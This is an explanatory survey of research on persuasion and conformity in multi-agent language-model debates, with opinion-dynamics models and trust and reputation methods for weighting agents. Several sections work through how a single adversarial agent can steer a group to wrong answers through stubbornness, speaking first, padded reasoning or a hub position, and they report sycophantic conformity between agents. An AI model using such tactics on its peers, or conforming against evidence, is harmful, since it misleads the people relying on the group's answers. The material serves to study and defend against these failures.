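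## How one agent moves a group

An agent that goes along with the majority adds a vote but no information. Agents also change their answers for good reasons, however. One agent's influence on a group, and whether it helps or harms, depends on what makes its peers change their answers.

An agent may change the others' answers by offering better evidence, meaning a fact or a step of reasoning that they lacked and can check. An agent that answered 18 to the cube question should switch to 31 when a peer shows it the factors of 1001. Length, a confident tone, an expert label or coming first can also make a message more persuasive, without making its claim more likely to be true. Sometimes the reader conforms, changing its answer because its peers hold another one, whatever reasons they give. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking, has much the same effect in a debate.

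An experiment can help separate the reasons an agent changes its answer by controlling what the agent sees. As Qian describes it, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that reconsider their answers alone, agents that see only their peers' answers, and agents that also see their peers' reasoning. The agents working alone provide a baseline, since a model may change its answer simply because it is asked again. Extra changes among agents that see only answers point to conformity. Any further changes among those that also see the reasoning could come from its evidence or its form, and this comparison does not separate the two.

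Conformity can build on itself because when one agent gives in out of politeness, the next agent sees two peers with the same answer instead of one. Qian cites *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova et al., 2026) on how sycophancy spreads between agents.

### Who changed whose diagnosis

*A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* (Al Juboori, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each agent changed another's verdict. Three models chose a crop and a disease from fixed lists for each of 1,219 photographs of crop leaves. They first worked alone, then read one another's verdicts and reasons and answered twice more. An agent that changed its verdict had to name the peer that influenced it and cite something in the image that it had not mentioned before.

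The table shows how often each agent was credited with changing a peer's verdict and how often it named both crop and disease correctly when working alone.

| Persuader | Changed GPT-4.1 | Changed Grok 4.20 Fast | Changed Qwen3.5-9B | Total | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 17 | 882 | 899 | 36.6% |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 122 | – | 324 | 446 | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 145 | 10 | – | 155 | 18.3% |

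Al Juboori and colleagues conclude that persuasion was "decoupled from accuracy", mainly because Grok influenced the other agents but almost never changed its own answer, keeping its first disease verdict on 98.7% of images. But ranking the three agents by total influence gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and it was reasonable for Qwen, a small open model, to be swayed by Grok, which was right far more often. A pilot study with a different panel supports their conclusion better. The group's accuracy at identifying the crop fell from 82.0% to 79.0% after debate in that study, which they attribute to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker agent, persuading GPT-4.1 to abandon correct answers.

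Being so easy to persuade raised Qwen's accuracy from 18.3% to 30.4% in the main experiment. It changed its disease verdict on 575 images, which corrected 159 errors and introduced 37. The other 379 changes did not affect whether it was right. The group's accuracy hardly improved, from 35.9% to 36.0%, probably because Qwen mostly moved towards answers that GPT-4.1 had already given and that the group's weighted vote already tended to return.

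These counts show who moved whom, according to the agents themselves, but not why. A model can justify a change with an invented visual detail as easily as with a real one. In the pilot, a judge model scored how far the agents cited the same visual evidence, and the score rose from 5.80 to 7.25 over the debate. It ended at about 8 when the group's diagnosis was right and about 7 when it was wrong. This pattern could mean that good evidence was spreading, or that some leaves have obvious spots that every agent sees and diagnoses correctly.

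### Length, order and labels

*Disagreements in Reasoning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of form. It used models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and tested whether a persuader does better when the reader can see that reasoning. The persuader argued for a fixed wrong answer to a factual question. The researchers counted only questions that the reader had first answered correctly, so each time the persuader succeeded, the reader had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

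Readers adopted the wrong answer 46.3% of the time when it came without the reasoning and 65.8% of the time when it came with it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length, the rate was still 62.3%, so padding alone produced 16 of the 19.5 percentage points that the reasoning had added.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the coherence of the reasoning more than its length. The padding result fits poorly with that view, but another result gives it some support. When the message came with mismatched reasoning from another model, the persuasion rate dropped to 32.4%, well below the rate with no reasoning. Readers apparently noticed when the reasoning did not belong with the message, but they were much worse at noticing when a coherent case led to a wrong answer.

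Agents resisted persuasion better when they reasoned before responding. Stronger models also resisted better than weaker ones, but the persuader's ability made surprisingly little difference. Influence grew in some chains of agents, where the first model persuaded the third more often through the second than it could have directly.

The order in which agents speak can matter too. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked a leader agent to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from advisers. The correct answer is 0.32 pascals, but misleading advisers argued for a false friction formula that gives 0.125. With one supportive and one misleading adviser, the leader accepted the false answer in 30% of trials when the misleading adviser spoke first, and in none when the supportive adviser did.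 Even two misleading advisers never persuaded the leader when a supportive one spoke first.

Conformity alone does not easily explain this, because the order of the advisers mattered more than their number. Two misleading advisers with no supporter did less damage than one. Wiesmeier and colleagues suggest that the pair backed each other up too obviously.

When a misleading adviser spoke first, giving the advisers names or calling them experts made the leader easier to mislead. Wiesmeier and colleagues attribute this to greater credibility, but that can't explain why hiding the advisers' identities had the same effect. When a supportive adviser spoke between two misleading ones, the leader accepted the false answer in 26.7% of trials if the advisers were identified by number and 77% if they were anonymous.

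All of these trials used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model, as the leader, with instructions that included a warning about misleading advice. With one misleading adviser and no warning, it accepted the false answer every time. In the same test with the warning, GPT-4o and o3-mini never accepted the false answer. GPT-4o still gave the correct answer only 62% of the time, so an agent can reliably reject bad advice and still often get the problem wrong.

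### Why some agents hardly move

By contrast, Qian's committees kept over 90% of their first choices on opinion questions. In two-member debates, a member switched options in only 4.1 to 5.2% of the turns Qian examined.

In a follow-up, Qian privately instructed one of two agents to argue against the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other agent reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of replies, up from 25.7% in the natural debates, but it changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the intervention.

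One explanation is that many of Qian's agents probably agreed from the start. With no instruction about tone, 64.7 to 92.4% of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous message, and an agent whose peers already share its choice is under no pressure to change it. This is probably not the full explanation, because agents in the follow-up also kept their choices when Qian manufactured opposition, although that opposition lasted only one message.

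Qian's preferred explanation is that the agents share context. They all read the same question and draw on similar knowledge, so a peer can rarely add anything new. Qian therefore recommends giving agents different information or tools. The explanation is plausible for committees of capable models, but it doesn't hold as a general rule, because the three crop agents also saw the same photograph and instructions, and Qwen still changed its answer constantly.

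Zhao and colleagues found models easier to persuade on opinion questions than on factual ones. Their test was also easier to pass than Qian's, because a model that supported or opposed a claim only had to move to neutral, while Qian's agents had to choose a different survey answer. Zhao and colleagues' persuaders argued for an assigned answer, whereas the peers in Qian's study expressed their own views.

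The reader's strength probably matters most. GPT-4.1 and Grok kept their first disease verdicts throughout the crop debate on 85.8% and 98.7% of images respectively, close to what Qian found with newer models. Qwen kept its first verdict on only 42.2%. If so, the studies disagree less than they seem, because a debate can contain two agents that rarely change their verdicts and a third that follows them. But none of these experiments varied the question, the reader and the persuader's goal separately, so this remains a guess.

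Qian also measured how an agent's confidence changes once it has stated an answer. Before Qwen3.8-27B answered, it assigned an average probability of 45.9% to the option it would choose. Once its answer was in the conversation, that rose to 93.0%. For another model, Inkling, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer, not to anything a peer said. A model of influence therefore needs to account for an agent's tendency to stick to its earlier position as well as its peers' effect on it.

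### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published such a model in 1990 to describe how people revise their opinions in groups. It extends an older model by Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly average one another's opinions. In the extended version, each person can also stay attached to their initial opinion. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to debates among language models in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*.

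Let *b* be the probability that an agent currently gives to some answer. The agent's belief in the next round, *b′*, is

*b′* = γ*x* + (1 − γ)α*b* + (1 − γ)(1 − α)*p*

Here *x* is the agent's belief before it reads its peers' answers, and *p* is the weighted average of its peers' current beliefs. The weights add up to 1, and each one measures how much attention the agent gives a particular peer.

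Both γ and α lie between 0 and 1. Stubbornness, γ, is the weight the agent gives its starting belief, and it stays constant throughout the debate. Inertia, α, determines how the agent divides the remaining weight between its current belief and its peers' beliefs. An agent with high inertia but no stubbornness changes its belief slowly, but isn't pulled back towards its starting belief.

An agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.625 forms its next belief from 20% starting belief, 50% current belief and 30% peer average. If it starts with a belief of 0.8 in the right answer and its peers average 0.4, its belief in the next round is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If its peers' average stays at 0.4, its belief then falls to 0.62, then to 0.59, and eventually settles at 0.56.

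To find where any agent settles, set *b′* equal to *b* and solve:

*b* = (1 − *s*)*x* + *sp*, where *s* = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)]

The agent's susceptibility, *s*, is the weight on peers divided by the combined weight on peers and starting belief. In the example, *s* is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and the settled belief is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56, as before.

### One stubborn agent among agreeable peers

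If an adversary in the group never changes its belief (γ = 1) and its honest peers have no stubbornness (γ = 0), the peers' susceptibility is 1, provided their inertia is below 1. The adversary then eventually converts all of them, even if each gives it very little attention.

If everyone reads everyone else, the group can settle only on the adversary's belief. Once the group has settled, each honest agent's belief must equal the weighted average of its peers' beliefs. Consider the honest agent whose belief is furthest from the adversary's. None of its peers is further away, so the average can match its belief only if every peer it listens to is equally far away. One of those peers is the adversary, whose distance from itself is zero. The furthest honest agent must therefore be at distance zero too, and so must every other honest agent.

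The adversary needs neither a good argument nor a good reputation. It wins because everyone else keeps compromising and it doesn't.

The adversary may need many rounds to move the group, though. If the honest agents all start with the same belief and give the adversary a weight of *w*, the gap between them and the adversary is multiplied each round by 1 − (1 − α)*w*. With α = 0.5 and equal attention to every peer, two rounds close 44% of the gap in a group of three but only 11% in a group of ten. Closing half the gap takes about twelve rounds in a group of ten and about 137 in a group of 100. In this case, extra honest agents can limit the adversary's influence in a short debate, but in a long enough one they only delay the group's convergence on the adversary's belief.

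### The adversary's share of the outcome

Honest agents with some stubbornness don't give in completely. How much of the final outcome does the adversary then control?

Suppose that everyone reads everyone else, that all the honest agents have susceptibility *s*, and that each gives the adversary a weight of *w* and divides the remaining 1 − *w* equally among the honest agents. Let *A* be the adversary's belief, *X* the honest agents' average starting belief, and *H* their average belief once the debate has settled. Averaging the settling equation over the honest agents gives

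*H* = (1 − *s*)*X* + *s*[*wA* + (1 − *w*)*H*]

The honest average appears on both sides because honest agents also listen to one another. Some of what they hear from one another already came from the adversary, so its influence arrives indirectly as well. Collecting the *H* terms gives

*H* = [(1 − *s*)*X* + *swA*] / [1 − *s*(1 − *w*)]

So the adversary's belief makes up a fraction *sw*/(1 − *s*(1 − *w*)) of the honest average. The average over all *N* agents consists of the adversary itself, with weight 1/*N*, and the honest agents, with weight (*N* − 1)/*N*. The adversary's total share is therefore

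1/*N* + *w*(*N* − 1)*s* / (*N*(1 − *s*(1 − *w*)))

A share of 0.4 means that if the adversary's belief moves by 10 percentage points, the group's average belief moves by 4. The share measures influence on that average, not on the group's vote.

The formula is different for a star, in which a central agent exchanges messages with all the others and the others never talk to one another. Many systems have this shape because one agent coordinates the rest. If the adversary is at the hub, each honest agent hears only the adversary and settles at (1 − *s*)*x* + *sA*. The adversary's share is then 1/*N* + *s*(*N* − 1)/*N*, which does not depend on *w* because no other agent competes with the hub for attention.

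The results for *s* = 0.6 are as follows.

| Agents in the group | Everyone connected, equal weights | Everyone connected, *w* = 0.5 | Adversary at the hub of a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

### When more honest agents help

In the table's equal-weights column, *w* falls from 1/4 to 1/99 as the group grows, so the adversary has less direct influence on each peer, and less comes back through the others. In a large group, its share is about 1/((1 − *s*)*N*). At *s* = 0.6, it counts for about two and a half members. At *s* = 0.9, it would count for about ten, which could be serious in a group of twenty but not in a group of a thousand.

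If the adversary keeps half of everyone's attention, adding honest agents dilutes the adversary's own belief in the final average but doesn't make the other agents less persuaded. However large the group becomes, the adversary's share stays above *sw*/(1 − *s*(1 − *w*)), which is 3/7, or about 0.43, in this example. At the hub of a star, its share never falls below *s*.

Adding honest agents can reduce a single adversary's share towards zero only if the honest agents stay partly attached to their starting beliefs and the attention each gives the adversary shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If that attention stays fixed, extra agents help a little and then almost stop helping. If the honest agents are fully agreeable, extra agents don't change where the debate eventually settles.

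Abedini and colleagues derive the cases of shrinking and fixed attention, and work out when the adversary's share exceeds one half. If every agent is connected to every other, this happens when *w* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s* × (*N* − 2)/*N*. At *s* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.40 for five agents and 0.53 for ten, and it approaches 0.67 as the group grows. At that value of *s*, an adversary with more than two-thirds of its peers' attention would control more than half the outcome in a group of any size.

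An adversary can reverse a vote with a share below one half. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and every honest agent starts with a belief of 0.8 in the right one while the adversary starts at 0. If the adversary holds half of the honest agents' attention, they all settle at 4/7 × 0.8, or 0.46, and vote unanimously for the wrong answer. This happens even in a group of 100, where the adversary's share is only 0.43. With equal weights in a group of ten, the honest agents settle at 0.69 and all vote correctly.

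In the experiments on form, padding a message or speaking first made agents more persuasive. This suggests how one agent among 100 could get more than an equal share of attention, and may make it seem less far-fetched that it could hold half. Amayuelas and colleagues found that an adversary did proportionally similar damage over the rounds in groups of different sizes. That also looks more like fixed attention than equal attention, although their largest group had only six agents.

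The other way to protect a group is to change *s* or *w* directly. Abedini and colleagues used prompts to make honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive. This generally reduced the adversary's success, though it barely helped the smallest model they tested. But stubborn agents also resist correction, and stubbornness increases the influence of incompetent agents too. Abedini and colleagues therefore prefer a defence that gives less weight to agents that do poorly on questions whose answers the system's owner knows.

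### How well the model fits

The agents in Abedini and colleagues' experiments discussed questions in ordinary language for ten rounds, without seeing the equation. In each round, they reported a probability for every possible answer. One adversary in each group received a random wrong answer to defend. The researchers then looked for the model parameters that best reproduced the reported probabilities.

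The researchers used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 from ToolBench, where the agents had to choose the right software tool for a request. The table gives the share of the variation in reported beliefs that the model accounted for (R²), first when they fitted it to the whole debate, then when they fitted it up to round seven and predicted rounds eight to ten.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, fitted | CommonsenseQA, predicted | ToolBench, fitted | ToolBench, predicted |
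|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.962 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.976 | 0.945 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.956 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.903 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.927 | 0.857 | 0.944 | 0.899 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.853 | 0.772 | 0.851 | 0.766 |

This is a very good fit for such a simple rule, especially for the first three models. The predictions are more convincing than the fitted values, since a flexible enough curve can be fitted to almost any data. But predicting the last three rounds may not be very hard. Abedini and colleagues note that groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round seven might also do well. The model's predictions improved when the researchers updated its parameters after every round, which suggests that the agents' stubbornness or attention drifted during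 the debate.

The experiments also support the model's ranking of network shapes. Abedini and colleagues tested groups of six on questions that every honest agent had got right by the end when no adversary was present. They measured how often honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. The average rate was 0.65 with the adversary at the hub of a star, 0.33 with everyone connected, and 0.24 with the adversary at one of the star's outer positions. The formulas with *s* = 0.6 and equal weights give shares of 0.67, 0.36 and 0.26. Some of this match must be luck, because 0.6 is only an illustrative value and a rate of changed answers is not the same as a share of the average belief. The ranking is firmer evidence, and it held across the models tested.

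Group size also had roughly the predicted effect. When Abedini and colleagues went from four agents to eight, the adversary generally did worse, but the extra agents helped less when the adversary was at the hub. At *s* = 0.6, the formulas predict a fall from 0.50 to 0.28 when all agents are connected with equal weights, but only from 0.70 to 0.65 when the adversary is at the hub.

### What a linear model leaves out

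The model has no term for evidence. It represents both a proof and a confident bluff only as weighted beliefs, so a good fit cannot show which of them moved the group.

The model also can't describe discovery. Every belief in it is a weighted average of starting beliefs, so no agent can end up more confident in the right answer than the most confident agent was at the beginning. The group can still recover from a bad start, for example if its members each favour a different wrong answer but all give the right one some probability. But the model doesn't allow for an agent that reads two faulty solutions and works out a correct one nobody had considered.

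Real agents may also change more abruptly than the equation, which moves an agent a little in every round, would suggest. Qian's agents mostly kept their option or switched outright. After a peer had pushed back, agents that reported strong agreement switched in 55 to 100% of cases, depending on the committee, while those that still expressed mild disagreement switched in at most 3.1%. The 55 to 100% range comes from only 16 to 20 turns per committee, but the difference is large. An average over many such agents could look smooth even if no single agent changed gradually.

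The model also leaves out speaking order, because all its agents update at the same moment. One could give the first speaker a larger weight, but the model does not predict how much larger, so the weights have to come from data. Abedini and colleagues' data come from groups of four, six and eight agents, and the figures above for groups of 10 and 100 are calculated from the formula. The equal-weights figure for a group of 100 holds only if each agent reads 99 messages and gives them all equal attention, including the first and the longest.

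## Estimating reliability from an agent's record

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the weights describe how much attention agents happen to give one another. A designer could instead set the weights, giving more to agents that are right more often. The designer would first have to estimate how often each agent is right, and on which questions.

### One agent, several reliabilities

An agent's reliability depends on the kind of task. Suppose agent A gets 95% of mathematics questions right and 55% of medical ones, while agent B gets 70% and 85%. On a test with 80 mathematics questions and 20 medical ones, A scores 87% and B scores 73%. Anyone who used those totals to decide which agent to believe about a drug interaction would choose A, even though B is more accurate on medical questions.

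An agent can be more accurate than another on both easy and hard questions and still have a lower overall score, if it answered a larger share of hard ones. An agent that gets 90% of 90 easy questions and 30% of 10 hard ones right scores 84% overall. A better agent that gets all of 10 easy questions and half of 90 hard ones right scores 55%. A system that sends hard questions to its best agents will produce records like these.

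Ebrahimi's experiments show a reversal of this kind between real models. Teams of Mistral agents solved 12.0% of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.5% for teams of Qwen agents. On open-ended research questions, Mistral led by 86.0% to 59.0%. These scores are imperfect measures of reliability because three of the five agents on each team were adversaries and a judge model marked the research answers. When the agents communicated along a chain instead of through random links, Qwen led on the research questions too.

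*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) calls the reliability of language-model agents "highly context-dependent" and proposes a reputation profile that takes context into account. This leaves a smaller record in each context, which makes the estimates less precise. If an agent is right 80% of the time, a score from 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If those questions are split evenly among 20 subjects, each subject's score is based on five answers and has a standard error of 18 points.

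The boundaries between kinds of task are also unclear. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh scientific and spiritual testimony, gives fictional informants identical records and compares natural with spiritual explanations of the same event. If a model gives the record less weight for the spiritual explanation, the study treats that as a measure of how widely the record applies, not as an error.

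### What a vote is worth

Suppose a question has two options that are equally likely beforehand, and an agent is right with probability *p* whichever option is correct. The agent is then *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to vote for an option if that option is right as if it is wrong, so by Bayes' rule its vote multiplies the odds on that option by *p*/(1 − *p*). When agents make their errors independently, each vote multiplies the odds in turn. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the most accurate rule gives each agent the weight

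*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and picks the option with the larger total.

An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5, or 0.41. Five of the weaker agents have a combined weight of 2.03 and six have 2.43, so the strong agent outweighs five of them but not six. The strong agent has a 54% chance of being right when five weaker agents all disagree with it, and a 44% chance when six do. In an equal vote, two weaker agents would be enough to overrule it.

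An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its vote for one option counts towards the other. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses the same quantity, the log-odds of reliability, as an upper limit on how much a report can count as evidence. In its experiment, a reporter draws a coloured chip from one of two urns and announces the colour. The announcement cannot count for more than this limit, however clearly the colour identifies the urn.

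With *K* options, and wrong votes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight becomes ln((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). On a four-option question, three agreeing agents with 60% reliability now outweigh one with 90%, because three independent agents would rarely choose the same wrong option by chance. Language models often choose the same wrong option, as those tested on Colombian law did, and the formula then gives their agreement far too much weight.

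### Turning a record into a probability

The simplest estimate of *p* is the fraction of past questions the agent got right. But an agent that has answered one question, correctly, would then have an estimated reliability of 1 and an infinite weight. Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail's beta reputation system, published in 2002, avoids this. After *r* successes and *s* failures, it estimates reliability as

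(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

This is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of *p* is. The curve starts flat, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible, and each result reshapes it. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

| Record | Fraction right | Beta estimate | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | – | 0.50 | 0 |
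| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 2.40 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 2.11 |

The formula rates an agent with 10 successes out of 10 slightly higher than one with 90 out of 100, although the shorter record leaves much more doubt. The standard deviation of the curve is 0.08 for the first agent and 0.03 for the second. A designer who knows more about the agents can change the imaginary results. For four-option questions, for example, one imaginary success and three imaginary failures start an unknown agent at 0.25, the rate for guessing.

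### Reports from third parties

An agent with little experience of a peer can ask other agents about theirs, but they may be mistaken or lying. TRAVOS, a trust model that Luke Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, therefore also tracks how reliable those agents' reports have been.

In TRAVOS, an agent first builds a beta distribution from its own dealings with the peer. If enough of the distribution lies close to its average, the agent relies on its own experience alone. Otherwise, it collects other agents' counts of successes and failures. For each reporter, it compares similar past reports with the outcomes of its own dealings with the agents they described, and estimates the probability, ρ, that the current report is accurate. It then moves the report's average and standard deviation towards those of a uniform distribution, keeping only a fraction ρ of the difference.

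Suppose the agent has seen a peer succeed three times and fail once, which gives an estimate of 0.67. A reporter claims 18 successes and 2 failures. Taken at face value, the report would raise the estimate to 0.85. If ρ is 0.25, the report's average drops from 0.86 to 0.59 and its standard deviation rises from 0.07 to 0.23. A beta distribution with those values corresponds to about 1.0 success and 0.4 failures, so the report of 20 dealings now counts as fewer than 1.5 dealings. The combined estimate is 0.68, close to the agent's own.

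FIRE, by Dong Huynh, Nicholas Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt, draws on four kinds of evidence: the agent's own experience, rules about roles (such as trusting members of the same organisation), reports from witnesses, and references from past partners that the peer itself supplies. It averages them, giving more weight to the kinds with more ratings and more recent ones. Peers choose which references to show, so FIRE normally gives references less weight than direct experience. A benchmark result that a company publishes about its own model is a reference of this kind. An extension also scores each witness, and lowers the score when the witness's ratings differ from what the agent later experiences.

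Both methods give each agent its own view of its peers. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, instead computes one global score for each agent. Each agent subtracts its bad experiences with a peer from its good ones, replaces negative results with zero, and scales the results so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. An agent's global score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the rater's own global score.

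Repeating the calculation resolves the apparent circularity. Suppose A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C; B gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to C; and C divides its trust equally between A and B. All three start with a score of 1/3. After one step, A has 0.47, B has 0.43 and C has 0.10. After a few more steps, the scores settle at about 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13. A clique whose members rate only one another could keep all the trust it receives, so EigenTrust also returns a fixed share at every step to a few agents that the operator trusts from the start.

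An EigenTrust score is an agent's share of the group's trust, not its probability of being right, so it can't go into the log-odds formula. The score also depends on agents being able to tell good experiences from bad. This is harder with diagnoses than with file downloads, because people usually notice a corrupted file, but an agent may never find out that a diagnosis it accepted was wrong.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

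In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating doctors' error rates when nobody knows the patients' true condition. Applied to agents, the method starts with a guess at the correct answer to each question, such as the majority's answer. It uses these guesses to estimate how often each agent gives each response for each presumed answer. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the agents that now look more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

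Agreement alone can reveal accuracy, as a case with three agents shows. On two-option questions, let *d* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is an agent's reliability, so *d* is 0 for an agent that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. If two agents make errors independently, they agree with probability (1 + *d*₁*d*₂)/2. Agents A, B and C with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have *d* values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%.

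Now work backwards from the three agreement rates. They give products of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of A's *d*. That makes *d* 0.8 and A's reliability 0.9, without an answer key. (The same rates would also fit three agents that were wrong 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, so someone has to assume that the agents are mostly better than guessing.)

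The calculation fails badly when agents share their errors. Suppose A's reliability is still 0.9, but B and C are clones with a reliability of 0.6 that always give the same answer. Each agrees with A 58% of the time. The same arithmetic gives B and C a reliability of 1.0 and A a reliability of 0.58. A, the best agent, looks almost useless because it often disagrees with two copies of a mediocre one. Asking more questions makes these estimates more precise but doesn't correct them.

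Debate makes this problem worse. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and Kumar, 2026) compared agents that debated with agents that reflected on their own answers. Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, and the agents' correctness became more correlated in longer debates. Anyone applying the Dawid-Skene method to a debate should therefore use the answers the agents gave before they read one another's, and count each clone group as one agent.

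### Dynamic reputation filtering

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) had language models rate one another in *DRF*. In their system, dynamic reputation filtering, each agent proposes a solution and the others score it. The system averages those scores, giving more weight to raters with higher reputations. Each agent's reputation *r* starts at 0.5. If its average score *w* reaches a threshold, *r* rises by 0.1 × *w* × (1 − *r*), so an average score of 0.9 would raise a reputation of 0.5 to 0.545.

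Differences in the raters' reputations have a limited effect. Each rater's weight is proportional to *e* raised to its reputation, which lies between 0 and 1, so the most trusted rater counts for at most about 2.7 times as much as the least trusted. Lou and colleagues intend agents to lose more reputation for worse answers, but their printed formula for bad scores subtracts 0.1 × *w* × *r*, which makes the penalty smaller as the score falls.

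To choose agents for the next task, the system combines reputation and cost with a bonus for agents it has rarely tried. Without the bonus, an agent that was unlucky early on might never be chosen again. When the system chose three out of 18 agents to write code, it solved 92.9% of the problems, against 88.3% for the best competing system. On logic puzzles, where it chose five agents, it scored 70.5% against 66.2%.

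These tests were fairly gentle. Every agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, and the weak or malicious ones were told to give mostly wrong answers. The prompt for rating other agents didn't include this instruction, so even the malicious agents apparently rated their peers as competently as the others did. A real adversary would presumably lie in its ratings too.

### Credibility scoring

Ebrahimi's system, which weights agents' answers by their credibility scores, gets its feedback from a judge model. Every score starts at 0.5. After each question, the judge gives the team's final answer a reward between −1 and 1. The system then multiplies each agent's credibility by

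1 + η × contribution × reward

where η is a learning rate that limits how far one question can move a score.

Measuring an agent's contribution is the difficult part. If the agents do not communicate, the system uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in reward when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

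Suppose two agents are right, one is wrong, and the team earns 1 if a majority is right and 0 otherwise, including for a tie. Each correct agent gets 2/3 of the credit and the wrong one gets −1/3. If η is 0.1, the correct agents' credibility rises from 0.5 to 0.533, and the wrong agent's falls to 0.483. These changes go in the right direction because the team succeeded. After a failure, multiplying a negative contribution by a negative reward would raise the credibility of an agent that caused the failure, so the update must use only the size of each agent's contribution.

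When agents do communicate, removing one would change what the others wrote, so the system would have to rerun the debate for every possible team. Instead, the system has the judge read the transcript and divide responsibility among the agents. The judge in the main tests was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than any of the agents.

In teams with two honest agents and three adversaries, credibility scoring raised the Qwen agents' accuracy on school mathematics to 75.5%, from 65% with a coordinator that did not see the scores. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with credibility scoring stayed near 31% as the number of adversaries rose from one to four, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Simpler methods never exceeded 24% on these questions. A plain majority vote did better than credibility scoring on school mathematics, which Ebrahimi attributes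 to the judge's mistakes in assigning credit.

The method failed when the judge was weak. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model as the judge reduced the Qwen teams' accuracy on school mathematics by 54%. On a coding test, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded programs that didn't work. Teams using credibility scores solved 12% or 16% of the coding problems, depending on how the agents communicated, whereas a single agent had solved 32% before any communication. Ebrahimi concedes that a better judge might help, but adds that having that judge do the task itself might then be more effective.

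### Epistemic Context Learning

An agent could also judge its peers' reliability for itself from their past answers. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models learn to do this when training rewards only correct final answers. They gave small models two peers, one always right and one always wrong, along with both peers' answers to five earlier questions.

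After training, a small Qwen model that could see its peers' reasoning solved 86.5% of a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell only to 81.1% when the peers' reliability was swapped on the test question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have adopted that peer's wrong answer, but this one mostly ignored the history and judged the current answers. When both peers were wrong, accuracy dropped to 48.7%, below the 64.9% the same model reached when trained to work alone.

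Epistemic Context Learning has two stages. In the first, the agent sees only the history, from which it summarizes each peer's reliability and names the most trustworthy peer. In the second, it sees the summary, the new question and the peers' current answers, but not the history. Because the agent judges reliability before it sees the current answers, it cannot base that judgment on which answer sounds best.

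For smaller models, Zhou and colleagues added training with a separate reward for stage one, which was 1 if the model named the reliable peer and 0 otherwise. On the mathematics problems, this raised accuracy with visible reasoning to 100%, compared with 94.6% when both stages learned only from the final answer. When they added the same reward without separating the stages, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 75.7%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

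Their harder tests used four peers. In the adversarial version, one peer was always right and the other three argued persuasively for wrong answers. The table gives results for larger models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These models used the two stages without extra training and saw only their peers' answers.

| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Two stages | Two stages, reliability swapped | Two stages, all peers wrong |
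|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.5% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 35.0% |

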